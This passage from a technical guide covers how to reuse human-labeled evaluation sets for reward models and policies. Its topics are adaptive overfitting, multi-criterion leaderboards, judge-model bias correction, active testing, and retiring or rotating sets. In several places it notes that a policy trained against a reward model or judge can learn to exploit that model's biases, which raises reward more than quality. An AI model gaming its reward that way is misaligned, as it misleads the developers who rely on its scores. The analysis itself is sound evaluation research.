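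The error bound does not cover the reward-model task, because its score was log-loss, which can exceed 1. To get the guarantee for a reward model, a team can have the server compare versions by their agreement with the human labels. Developers can still use log-loss for training and on the development set.

### Several criteria at once

The Ladder protects a set because few versions can become the best by a clear margin. More versions can do so when annotators rate each response on several criteria, such as helpfulness, safety and style. Suppose version A scores 80% on helpfulness and 60% on safety, version B scores 60% and 80%, and version C scores 72% on both. A is best for helpfulness, B for safety, and C when both count equally. If the server reports the best version for any weighting a developer asks about, all three can produce new feedback.

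Allouah and Duchi count how many successive versions can each beat all earlier ones by a minimum margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 5 points, the maximum is 21, since a score can rise by 5 points at most 20 times. If developers can rank versions on any one of three criteria but cannot combine them, the maximum is 61. If they can combine the criteria with any weights, the maximum can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

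The number of labels needed to keep every reported best score accurate over k submissions therefore falls into two regimes. This holds when the tolerance and failure probability are constant, the weights can be chosen freely, and the reporting mechanism is the best possible.

| Number of criteria | Labels needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Grows as log k |
| At least on the order of log k | Grows as √k |

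Increasing the number of submissions k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Between the log k and √k regimes, the penalty for adaptive use grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √k. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k penalty remains even if the server gives no scores and identifies only a version close to the best.

The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it does not determine whether three or ten criteria are too many for a particular set. It shows that the milder growth rate depends on keeping the number of criteria small. Letting developers rank versions on one criterion at a time is much safer than letting them choose the weights, because with single-criterion rankings the √k rate appears only when the number of criteria is on the order of k.

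#### Attacks on four benchmarks

To test the danger on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one model or the other. Each router followed a random rule fixed before the attack, so none had learned anything from the benchmark. They then used the feedback to select promising routers and combined them by majority vote into a final router.

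The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. Under scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. Under Pareto feedback, the attacker saw the router's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The researchers called the final router a false winner if it ranked first among the real models on the reused items but not on a separate held-out set.

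| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | 95% | 49% |

In 250 trials per benchmark, the final router never ranked first on the held-out items. On HELM Capabilities, the Pareto attacker's router had an average rank between first and second on the reused items, but between fifth and sixth on the held-out ones.

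Pareto feedback revealed far more scores to the attacker than scalar feedback did. On HELM Capabilities, it revealed the scores of about 1,000 random routers per trial, compared with about two under scalar feedback. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never set an overall record, which explains the scalar rate of 1%. The scalar rate of 76% on LiveBench probably reflects ordinary selection bias, because the attacker chose among about 2,000 routers using only 204 items. Revealing only new records does not make a small set safe to use with thousands of candidates.

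Requiring a minimum improvement of half a point on HELM Capabilities reduced the false-winner rate to 67% under Pareto feedback and 8% under scalar feedback. Larger minimums reduced it further but also withheld real improvements, which eventually made the published best score less accurate.

These attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. A team that compares a few dozen reward models is in a very different position. The closest ordinary equivalent is an automated search that keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all criteria, then merges or recombines the ones it kept.

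#### Turning several ratings into one answer

The simplest protection is to set the weight of each criterion before the search begins. With fixed weights, the problem is the same as for an ordinary score, however many criteria go into it. If developers try different weights after seeing the result, that counts as another query.

An average can hide a serious failure on one criterion, so a team may prefer to set a minimum for each. It could pass a reward model only if its agreement with the human ratings exceeds 75% on helpfulness, 75% on style and 85% on safety, and tell developers only whether the model passed overall. With 2,000 comparisons rated on all three criteria and a tolerance of 5 points, the team can answer eight such queries. It could answer ten if there were only one criterion, because only one score per version would have to be accurate instead of three. If the team tells developers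 the result on each criterion, there are eight possible replies instead of two, and it can answer only three queries.

### Where developers should get the detail

A pass/fail answer leaves out most of what an engineer needs to fix a model. A reward model that falls 0.1 points short of the threshold gets the same result as one whose labels were reversed by a bug. The result also doesn't show whether the problem is safety, programming questions or a preference for long answers. Developers may abandon a good idea because it narrowly failed by chance.

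The development set should supply this detail, including individual mistakes, subgroup results and scores on each criterion. Developers should run every version on it before using a validation query. A version that scores 55% there after its predecessor scored 78% probably has a bug and should not be run on the validation set.

When developers need slightly more guidance, a three-way reply is a reasonable compromise. The server can distinguish a clear failure from a score within, say, 3 points of the pass mark. In the example of 2,000 comparisons, this reduces the number of queries from ten to seven.

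The last query is an exception. Once the team has decided never to test another version on a set, the server can reveal everything about the final result, including the items and labels.

The people deciding whether to release an accepted version will also want an estimate of how good it is. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another small holdout set for such estimates. In a three-tier design, this is the sealed test set. If the team plans to use it again for a later release, the people making the decision can see the exact score and its interval, but they should tell the developers only whether the version passed.

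## Getting more precision from each human label

The query budgets above assume independent labels, but 2,000 human labels can carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. A team can improve precision without buying more labels by choosing carefully which items people judge or by combining human labels with a judge model's verdicts.

### Why some labels add less than others

A reward model finds some comparisons harder than others, and annotators disagree about the same comparison. Suppose r annotators judge each of n comparisons independently, and the reward model's score is its average agreement with them. Then

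variance of the score = (B + W/r)/n

where B is the variance between comparisons in the share of annotators who agree with the reward model, and W is the average variance between judgments of the same comparison. Extra judgments on old comparisons shrink only the W term, while new comparisons shrink both.

For example, suppose 80% of annotators prefer the same response in every comparison, and the reward model picks that response 75% of the time. Its average agreement with a single annotator is 65%, B is 0.0675 and W is 0.16.

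| Labels | How the team uses them | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 comparisons, one judgment each | 1.51 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 comparisons, two judgments each | 1.21 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 comparisons, one judgment each | 1.07 points |

The 1,000 second judgments add as much precision as 542 new comparisons would. In general, when every comparison gets a second judgment, each one adds W/(2B + W) times as much precision as a first judgment on a new comparison. This ratio is less than 1 whenever B is above zero. Second judgments are the better purchase here only if a new comparison, including its prompt and responses, costs more than about 1.85 times as much as another judgment.

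A small double-labeled sample is still useful for measuring W, which is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. Subtracting W from p(1 − p), where p is the average agreement, gives B.

Replacing single judgments with a majority vote changes what the score measures. In the example, a majority of three annotators picks the generally preferred response 89.6% of the time, so the reward model's score rises from 65% to 69.8% without any change to the model. A team should therefore use the same number of judgments per item in every tier.

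Several comparisons from one prompt also overlap in what they measure. With m comparisons per prompt and a correlation of ρ between results on the same prompt,

effective number of comparisons = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 2,000 comparisons come from 500 prompts and the correlation between comparisons on the same prompt (ρ) is 0.2, they give as much precision as 1,250 independent comparisons. The cautious choice for query budgets is to count only the 500 prompts, which assumes that ρ is 1.

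A small pool of annotators limits precision however many items they label. If a reward model's agreement rate varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, a pool of seven contributes a standard error of 1.9 points by itself, compared with 0.7 for a pool of 50. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relies on human experts, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and notes that adding newer models becomes harder as the organizers lose access to the original experts.

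### Labeling only where two versions disagree

When two reward models pick the same response, the human label gives both the same score. If a new version changes 10% of the old version's choices, labels on the other 90% add nothing to the estimate of the difference between the two versions.

Renggli and colleagues use this fact to reduce the number of labels that ease.ml/ci needs. The software runs both versions on unlabeled items and checks that they disagree on no more than a share p of them. Annotators then label only the disputed items. For a single comparison of two versions, the number of labels is at most about

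ln(4/δ)/h(ε/p), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

With p at 10%, a tolerance ε of 1 point and a failure probability δ of 0.01%, this comes to 2,188 labels, drawn from about 21,900 unlabeled items. Estimating the two scores separately with the same tolerance and failure probability would take about 198,000 labels.

The saving requires a large, easily obtained supply of unlabeled items, which for a reward model means tens of thousands of prompts with two responses each. These must be a random sample from a source that doesn't change. The figure also covers only one test. For 32 versions with visible pass/fail answers, Renggli and colleagues calculate that about 67,000 unlabeled items are needed, so up to 6,700 of them could need labels for any one version. The disputed items for later versions will often have labels already, which reduces the number of new labels needed.

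At the 5 seconds per label that Renggli and colleagues assume, 2,188 labels take three hours. At two minutes per comparison, they take 73 hours. A team that accepts 95% confidence and a normal approximation needs far fewer. If the versions are about equally good, the number of labels is roughly

(1.96p/ε)²

which is 384 for the same disagreement rate and tolerance. At a disagreement rate of 5% it is 96, and at 20% it is about 1,540.

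Balachandran (2026) proves in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that no method can improve much on this dependence on the square of the disagreement rate. His protocol also identifies updates that need no labels. If two versions disagree on at most 0.6% of items, the new one can't be more than 0.6 points worse, so it passes a tolerance of 1 point. In his tests on classification tasks, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When labels were needed, the protocol used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labeling items regardless of disagreement.

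These small losses can add up. Ten successive updates that each pass a tolerance of 1 point could together lower the score by almost 10 points, so a team should occasionally compare the latest version with a much older one.

If the team labels only some of the disputed items, it must choose them without knowing what the label will be. Balachandran gives the example of a pipeline that sends an item for review after a user complains. Complaints are more common when the model is wrong, so the labeled items would overstate its error rate. A judge model may help choose the items, as long as every disputed item has some minimum chance of selection and the estimate adjusts for those chances.

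The method works for reward models because their result on a stored comparison depends only on which response they pick. It doesn't work for policies because two policies write different responses to almost every prompt, so nearly every prompt is in dispute. Balachandran excludes such evaluations from his guarantee.

### Correcting a judge model's average error

A judge model can grade thousands of a policy's responses cheaply, but its verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a smaller number of human labels to estimate that bias and subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the method for scores of 0 or 1, such as whether a new policy beats the current one on a prompt. The judge grades N prompts alone, while both the judge and a person grade n others:

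estimate = (judge's average on the N prompts) + (average of human verdict minus judge verdict on the n prompts)

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the second term removes the judge's average error. A poor judge makes that term noisier.

Suppose people compare a new policy with the current one on 500 prompts, and a judge grades the same 500.

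| | Judge prefers new policy | Judge prefers current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new policy | 230 | 45 |
| Person prefers current policy | 70 | 155 |

The new policy wins 55% of the human verdicts and 60% of the judge's, so the judge overstates the policy's win rate by 5 points. On 10,000 other prompts, the policy wins 59% of the judge's verdicts. Subtracting 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

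Adding the judge to the 500 human labels reduces the standard error only from 2.22 points to 2.19. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that Var(human − judge) equals the rate at which the two disagree, minus the square of the judge's average error. Here that is 0.23 − 0.05², or 0.2275, which gives the standard error of 2.19 points after adding the small first term.

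A weighted version does better. It takes a share λ of the corrected estimate and 1 − λ of the plain human average, with

λ = Cov(human, judge)/((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

In the example, λ is 0.52, the estimate is 54.5% and the standard error is 1.90 points. The 500 human labels are now as precise as 686 would be on their own. With the best λ, the weighted version is never less precise than the human labels alone, but a team that estimates λ from very few labels may get it wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software package that makes the estimate of λ more stable and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

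### How much a judge model can save

Grading more prompts with the judge soon stops helping. However many it grades, the share of human labels saved can't exceed ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts. In the example, ρ² is 0.28, so grading even a million prompts would save at most 28% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better when the labels are a random sample and the judge answers 0 or 1.

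They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model's score, so such a judge can save at most half the labels. This case can arise when a team uses a judge to test a reward model. Suppose the reward model picks the human-preferred response 75% of the time and the judge does so 72% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, ρ² is only 0.15, so the judge saves at most 15% of the labels.

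A policy's score is a win rate, often near 50%, and a judge usually agrees with people more often than that. In that case the theorem doesn't apply, but the limit of ρ² still does. If the human and judge win rates are both 50%, the limits are as follows.

| Judge's agreement with human verdicts | Largest share of human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 68% | 13% |
| 77% | 29% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 93% | 74% |

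Dorner and colleagues measured ρ² on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses and GPT-4 acted as judge, the possible saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving was often much smaller, and exceeded half only when leading models judged a far weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a single verdict consistently increased the saving, but not above half for models as good as the judge.

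These judges are now old, but a newer one did no better at predicting human preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human verdicts on pairs of chatbot responses. It could save only about 13% of the labels, by the calculation in the table. The paper trains a classifier to predict which comparisons the judge and the person will agree on. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

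A high agreement rate can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose 95% of a policy's responses are safe, and a judge marks a random 95% of responses as safe. The judge agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time and its average error is zero, but its verdicts save no labels because they are unrelated to the human labels. A team should therefore calculate ρ² from its own labeled sample before relying on a judge.

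A judge can save more labels when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, Dorner and colleagues' limit on savings rises from half the labels to three quarters. Sampling separately within groups of prompts may also help, but in their experiments precision rarely more than doubled for leading models. The same limits apply when crowdworkers stand in for experts.

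Skipping the correction is a worse mistake than expecting too much from it. Arawjo found that standard statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement with humans was "almost perfect".

### When the judge was tuned on the same labels

The correction fails if the team has already used the 500 human labels to improve the judge. Suppose the new policy's true win rate is 55%, and an engineer edits the judge's prompt until it matches 90% of those labels and its errors on them average to zero. If the judge still puts the win rate at 59% on new prompts, the correction subtracts nothing and leaves the 4-point error in place.

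The unweighted formula then subtracts nothing and returns 59%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 62% that excludes the true rate. The interval is also too narrow, because the judge disagrees with people much less on the tuned prompts than elsewhere. Grading more prompts with the judge narrows the interval further without reducing the error.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a similar problem with subgroup estimates, where an estimator looks too accurate if the team checks it against the labels used to build it. Arawjo notes that judge-model systems rarely separate the labels used to adjust a judge from those used to validate it.

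The solution is to tune the judge on the development set and correct it with validation labels. If a program does all the tuning, it can also divide the labels into five parts, tune a separate judge on each group of four parts, and use the remaining part to correct that judge. This doesn't work if the tuning is done by an engineer who has read all five parts.

Each policy also needs its own correction. A judge that favors long responses will overrate a wordy policy more than a concise one, and a policy trained to score well with the judge may learn to exploit this bias. Correcting the new policy's win rate with human labels on an older policy's responses would miss the change in the judge's error.

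### Choosing which items to label

Active testing chooses a subset of a large unlabeled pool for annotators to label, and uses it to estimate a model's average performance on the whole pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) defines the goal as the smallest error for a fixed number of labels, without bias. The team gives uncertain items a higher chance of selection and then divides each selected item's result by that chance. For a pool of N items,

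estimate = (1/N) × sum over labeled items of (result/chance of selection)

Without this adjustment, oversampling difficult items would lower the score.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of the 8,000 items where it is confident and 50% of the 2,000 where it is unsure. With 500 labels, the most precise estimate of overall accuracy comes from drawing about 318 items from the confident group and 182 from the unsure group. Weighting each group's average by its size gives a standard error of 1.23 points, compared with 1.55 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need about 800 labels to match that precision.

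The gain is much smaller for noisy preferences. If a reward model matches the annotators' choices on 78% of the comparisons where it is confident and 52% of the rest, with half the comparisons in each group, the best allocation improves precision only as much as 9% more labels would. Annotators disagree almost as much on the comparisons where the model is confident as on the rest, so the team can safely skip few items.

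The team also needs to predict which items are uncertain, usually with a second model called a surrogate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that surrogates requiring much less compute still gave accurate estimates.

Some methods always label the most uncertain items instead of giving every item a known chance of selection. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (*Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, 2020) train a predictor that converts a model's confidence into an expected accuracy, then ask people to label the items where the prediction is least certain. They report needing 80% to 100% fewer labels for the same error on three small classification datasets. Their estimate depends on the predictor being right about the unlabeled items, whereas sampling with known chances gives an unbiased estimate even when the surrogate is wrong.

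### Predicting a full score from a small subset

Another approach uses the results of earlier models to find a few items that predict a new model's score on the whole set. *Anchor Points* (2023) picks a small representative subset of a large benchmark and estimates how a new model would do on the rest. This mostly saves computing time for a reward model with stored labels, but it could save human labels for a policy, because people would judge its responses to perhaps 50 prompts instead of 1,000.

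Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. The methods could use a new model's results on at most 50 items. When the new models were drawn at random from the same collection as the earlier ones, a simple method picked 50 items at random and predicted the full score with a regression fitted to earlier models' results. Its average error was 37% lower than that of the plain average of the 50 results. The choice of items mattered little, since searching through 10,000 random subsets for the best one raised the reduction only to 42%.

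When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most of the methods did no better than the plain average. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting still beat the plain average, by a modest amount. It uses the same idea as the judge correction, predicting a new model's result on each item from earlier models' results and then correcting the average prediction using the 50 items with real results.

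The failure matters because teams usually want to know whether a new version is better than all earlier ones. Within one training project, successive versions may be similar enough for the predictions to work. The predictions are more likely to fail after a change of base model or training method, when an accurate score is most valuable.

Carefully selecting tasks can produce less accurate estimates than choosing them at random. *cua-speedrun* (2026) predicted the scores of nine computer-use agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, from their results on 32 tasks. Random selection gave an average error of 5.95 points. A method based on item response theory, which models the difficulty of each task, gave an error of 8.08 points, and the best method gave 4.42.

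A fixed subset also concentrates reuse on fewer items. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) selects whole benchmarks instead of items. It warns that pruning could lead to overfitting on what remains, and leaves open how quickly a selection goes out of date.

### Using the same labels for other models

Stored comparisons can't score later policies, but they can serve later reward models. What they can measure depends on how the team chose them.

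| How the team chose the labels | What they can measure for a later reward model |
|---|---|
| Random sample | Its score and its difference from any other model |
| Random sample, combined with a judge not tuned on it | Its score, with a correction recalculated for that model |
| Items on which two earlier versions disagreed | Its difference from another version, once people label any disputed items still missing labels |
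| Active testing with recorded selection chances | Its score, possibly with a larger error |
| Small subset chosen from earlier results | Its predicted score, if it resembles the earlier models |

For example, suppose a later model reverses the pattern in the active-testing example and is right on 50% of the 8,000 items and 95% of the 2,000. The same 500 labels estimate its score with a standard error of 2.27 points, slightly worse than the 2.20 from a simple random sample. The loss of precision can be much greater if some items had a very small chance of selection, because a single result may then count for hundreds of items.

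A plain average over the items on which versions 12 and 13 disagreed is misleading for any later model. Those items are probably the hardest comparisons, so an outside reward model would score lower on them than on a random sample. A team that wants its labels to stay useful should start with a random sample and store any specially chosen items separately, with the reason for choosing them.

These results hold for models that developers built without using the labels. After adaptive use, each answer still counts against the query budget. The 686-label equivalent from the judge example can't replace n in the budget formulas, because they rely on the range of individual results, not on the smaller variance that the judge provides. The disagreement method is easier to combine with a budget because Renggli and colleagues include the number of possible versions in their calculation.

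*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a ranking method that stays valid when earlier preferences influence which tasks or models people compare next. It notes that most work combining judge and human verdicts assumes they don't. A team that sends more human comparisons to whichever policies currently look closest needs such a method, even if it never reuses a label.

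## Retiring, refreshing and rotating sets

A set of human labels can go out of date even if nobody exceeds its query budget. Users ask about new topics, annotators receive new instructions, and the policy stops writing responses like those in the stored comparisons. A team can retire the set (stop using it), refresh it (replace all its items at once), rotate it (replace a share of its items on a schedule) or demote it (move it to a more open tier).

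### Signs that a set needs replacing

| Trigger | How to detect it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted query budget | The evaluation server's log and alarm | Refresh the whole set |
| Growing gap between tiers | Growth in the gap since the first version | Refresh the more open of the two tiers |
| Leaked items | Text searches and memorization tests | Remove the leaked items, or the whole set if the extent is unknown |
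| Scores near the ceiling | Top versions too close to separate, and close to the best possible agreement | Collect harder items or more judgments per item |
| Changed user prompts | A comparison of stored prompts with recent ones | Reweight the set or rotate it |
| Changed labeling standards | New labels on a sample of old items | Relabel or refresh the whole set |
| Responses from an outdated policy | Human labels on the current policy's responses | Collect new responses and labels |

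The first two checks need only the records that the evaluation server already keeps. The others require extra work.

#### Leaked items

A team can search its own training data for the stored prompts and responses, but it can't search the data behind another company's base model. Memorization tests offer indirect evidence of whether that data included them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides one wrong option of a multiple-choice question and asks a model to guess it. Frequent exact guesses suggest that the model has seen the questions, although regular patterns in the options can also help it guess.

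For a preference set, the equivalent test gives the model a prompt and the first half of a stored response, then checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. The test is misleading if the same model, or a closely related one, generated the response.

*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, plans to test leading models on every question each year without web access and remove any question that most of them get right. This rule catches leaks, but it also removes questions whose answers have become common knowledge. The remaining questions will be harder on average, so an unchanged agent's score could fall.

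#### Scores near the ceiling

The highest possible agreement with human labels is usually well below 100%. If 80% of annotators prefer the same response in each comparison, a reward model that always picks the more popular response will agree with a single annotator 80% of the time. A model that scores 78% on such a set can gain only two points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. They measure how tightly the top five models cluster:

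index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score)/(standard error of the difference)

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks examined, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, classed as high or very high. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four of them.

A team shouldn't apply the published index directly to its own set. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n items had only √n. Suppose five reward models score between 75% and 78% on 2,000 comparisons. The published formula gives an index of 0.89, or high saturation. With the actual number of items, the index is 0.007, because a three-point difference on 2,000 items is larger than chance would usually produce. When the paper tested actual sizes, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the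 same saturation category, although their ranking changed little.

Refreshing a saturated set with similar items does not raise its ceiling. The team needs harder comparisons, or several judgments per comparison if annotator disagreement sets the limit.

#### Changed prompts and changed standards

Reweighting may be enough when only the mix of prompts has changed. Suppose programming makes up 10% of a 2,000-item set but 25% of current use, and a reward model scores 80% on programming and 68% on everything else. Its unweighted score is 69.2%, and its score weighted by current use is 71%. The reweighted score has a standard error of 1.09 points, compared with 1.01 for a new random sample of the same size. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of prompts that are missing from the old set.

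To detect a change in labeling standards, a team can mix 200 old comparisons into the annotators' normal work without marking them. If two annotators from the original pool agreed 68% of the time, new labels under unchanged standards should match the old ones at about that rate, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A match rate of 58% would be strong evidence that the standards have changed. The team should then avoid gradual rotation, which would mix items labeled under two different standards.

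### When the policy outgrows its comparisons

Training a policy with a reward model makes a comparison set go out of date even if users and annotators stay the same. Each stored comparison contains two responses, often from an earlier policy. The reward model learns from comparisons like these, and training then pushes the policy toward responses the reward model scores highly, including kinds the old comparisons never covered. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls a reward model in this position "stale".

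The team can't use the stored set to detect a change in a reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs. If the model agreed with people on 75% of the stored comparisons in January, it will agree with exactly 75% of them in June. This problem is different from an optimism gap, since it would arise even if the team had queried the set only once.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why collecting more comparisons of the first policy's responses doesn't keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. When a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best on those responses. A later policy produces different responses, for which another approximation would be better. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, the reward model's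 accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

#### Why reweighting old comparisons is difficult

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model between stages of policy training, giving more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

weight = (current policy's probability of a × current policy's probability of b)/(original policy's probability of a × original policy's probability of b)

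In a summarization experiment with a small model, this method raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by another reward model rather than by people. Only part of the gain came from reweighting. In a separate single-run comparison, the full method gained 12.1 points, 7.9 of which came from changing the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

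The same weights could in principle correct a score on an old evaluation set, but they vary too much. If the current policy makes each token 5% more likely than the original policy did, a pair of 200-token responses gets a combined weight of about 300 million. A few comparisons would then determine the score. Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variation by raising the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02 and removes most of the correction.

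#### How quickly agreement falls

The speed of the decline varies widely. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracked a frozen scoring model while an image generator trained against it. The correlation between the model's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the scoring model on newer images didn't restore the agreement, because the scoring model supplied the labels itself. The best correlation after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over four updates. New responses therefore help little without independent labels.

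*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its reward was calibrated on answers from four other models and then frozen, but it stayed accurate on a new policy's answers through 100 training steps. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, the experiment used questions with an answer key, so it is weak evidence about preferences over style or helpfulness.

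The rate is hard to predict, so a team has to measure it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that over-optimization is hard to detect without labels in the region the policy is exploring. Suppose a reward model agrees with 75% of 2,000 stored comparisons but only 66% of 400 new comparisons between responses from the current policy. Chance could explain a difference of about 5 points at 95% confidence, so the 9-point drop is probably real.

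The new pairs may be harder, because a well-trained policy often writes two responses of similar quality. Having two annotators judge some of them would show whether people also agree less often. Comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous release tests more directly for reward model errors that the policy has learned to exploit. If the reward model prefers the current policy in 85% of these pairs and people prefer it in 60%, training has raised the reward far more than the quality.

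In iterated training, a team collects comparisons from each successive policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) considers training each new reward model on the latest round, on all rounds together or on a sample from them. Pooling rounds may help training, but an evaluation should report each round separately, because an average over five rounds could hide a large drop in the latest one.

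#### What fresh comparisons can't tell a team

Agreement on newer responses still doesn't guarantee a better policy after training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model in place of human preferences. The correlation between a reward model's agreement score and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

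A different adjustment ignores a mistake if the reward model scores the rejected response below the policy's current average, since training generally won't push the policy toward that response. This adjustment usually did better, although the correlation remained weak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in judge models for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering had higher validation accuracy but often gave worse results when a policy trained against them. A team therefore still needs people to judge the trained policy's responses before release.

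### Full replacement, rotation and retirement

Full replacement removes the accumulated bias all at once, but it interrupts the series of scores and requires a large batch of labels. Rotation spreads the labeling over time and keeps most items the same from month to month. Retirement requires no new labels but ends the series.

If a reward model has a true score of 70% and is evaluated on 2,000 comparisons, replacing the whole set changes its measured score by chance, with a standard error of 1.4 points, even though the model is unchanged. Replacing 200 comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.5 points, but after ten such rotations the standard error of the total change is again 1.4 points.

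Rotation reduces bias less than it may appear to. Suppose each month of development adds 0.3 points to the optimism gap on the items in the set that month. The table compares three plans that each use 2,000 new labels every ten months.

| Plan | Optimism gap at the end of each month |
|---|---|
| Replace everything every ten months | Rises from 0.3 to 3.0 points, average 1.65 |
| Replace the oldest tenth every month | Steady at 1.65 points |
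| Replace a random tenth every month | Approaches 3.0 points |

Replacing the oldest tenth keeps the gap steady without lowering its average. Replacing a random tenth does worse because some items stay in the set for years.

#### Why rotation doesn't restore the budget

A set of 2,000 comparisons can answer ten visible pass/fail queries at a tolerance of 5 points. Replacing 200 of the comparisons after the tenth answer doesn't allow even one more query. Version 11 still depends on all ten answers, and 1,800 of the comparisons that produced those answers are still in the set. Version 11 could take 1,024 forms, the same number as before the rotation. Together with the 1,023 possible earlier versions, that makes 2,047, which exceeds the set's limit of 1,101.

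An earlier answer stops counting only when every item that contributed to it has left the set. If the team replaces the oldest tenth each month, this takes ten months. Suppose it makes k queries in each ten-month cycle, on the same pattern every time. Each query then comes after k − 1 answers that still count, so the number of possible versions over the cycle is

k × 2^(k−1)

This is 1,024 with eight queries, which is within the limit, and 2,304 with nine. Full replacement allows ten queries for the same number of labels, because no earlier answers precede the first query on a new set.

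Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, prove guarantees for a set that grows while an analyst queries it. When the server adds noise to its answers, the privacy loss from each query is proportional to 1/t², where t is the number of items at the time. With the same amount of noise, a query on 2,000 items adds a quarter as much privacy loss as one on 1,000. New items reduce the loss from later queries, but the total still includes the full loss from earlier ones. The theorem covers adding items to a set and doesn't address removing old ones.

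#### When to retire a set without a successor

Retiring a set makes sense when it no longer informs any decision, for example because every serious candidate has reached the ceiling on a task the team considers solved. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark can reflect real mastery. The team can still run the old set occasionally to catch breakdowns. A reward model whose score suddenly drops from 79% to 60% has a problem, even if the 79% was slightly inflated.

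### Semi-stable sampling at Bing

Microsoft continuously measures the quality of its search engine, Bing, by having people judge the results for a sample of searches. Astrakhantsev, Chittajallu and colleagues (2022) designed semi-stable sampling, a method for rotating this sample.

1. Give every search in the logs a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Select the N searches with the highest numbers and have people judge their results.
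3. The next month, update the logs. Searches that no longer occur drop out, new ones receive a number, and the rest keep the number they had.
4. Divide the searches at random into ten groups and draw new numbers for one group. Each following month, do the same for another group.
5. Select the top N again, and send only results without stored judgments to the annotators.

Most searches with high numbers keep them, so the samples overlap. Each sample is also a valid random sample of the current logs, because which numbers are redrawn doesn't depend on their values. If common searches have a higher chance of selection, replacing some of the selected searches directly can bias the sample, because the most common ones tend to be drawn again as replacements.

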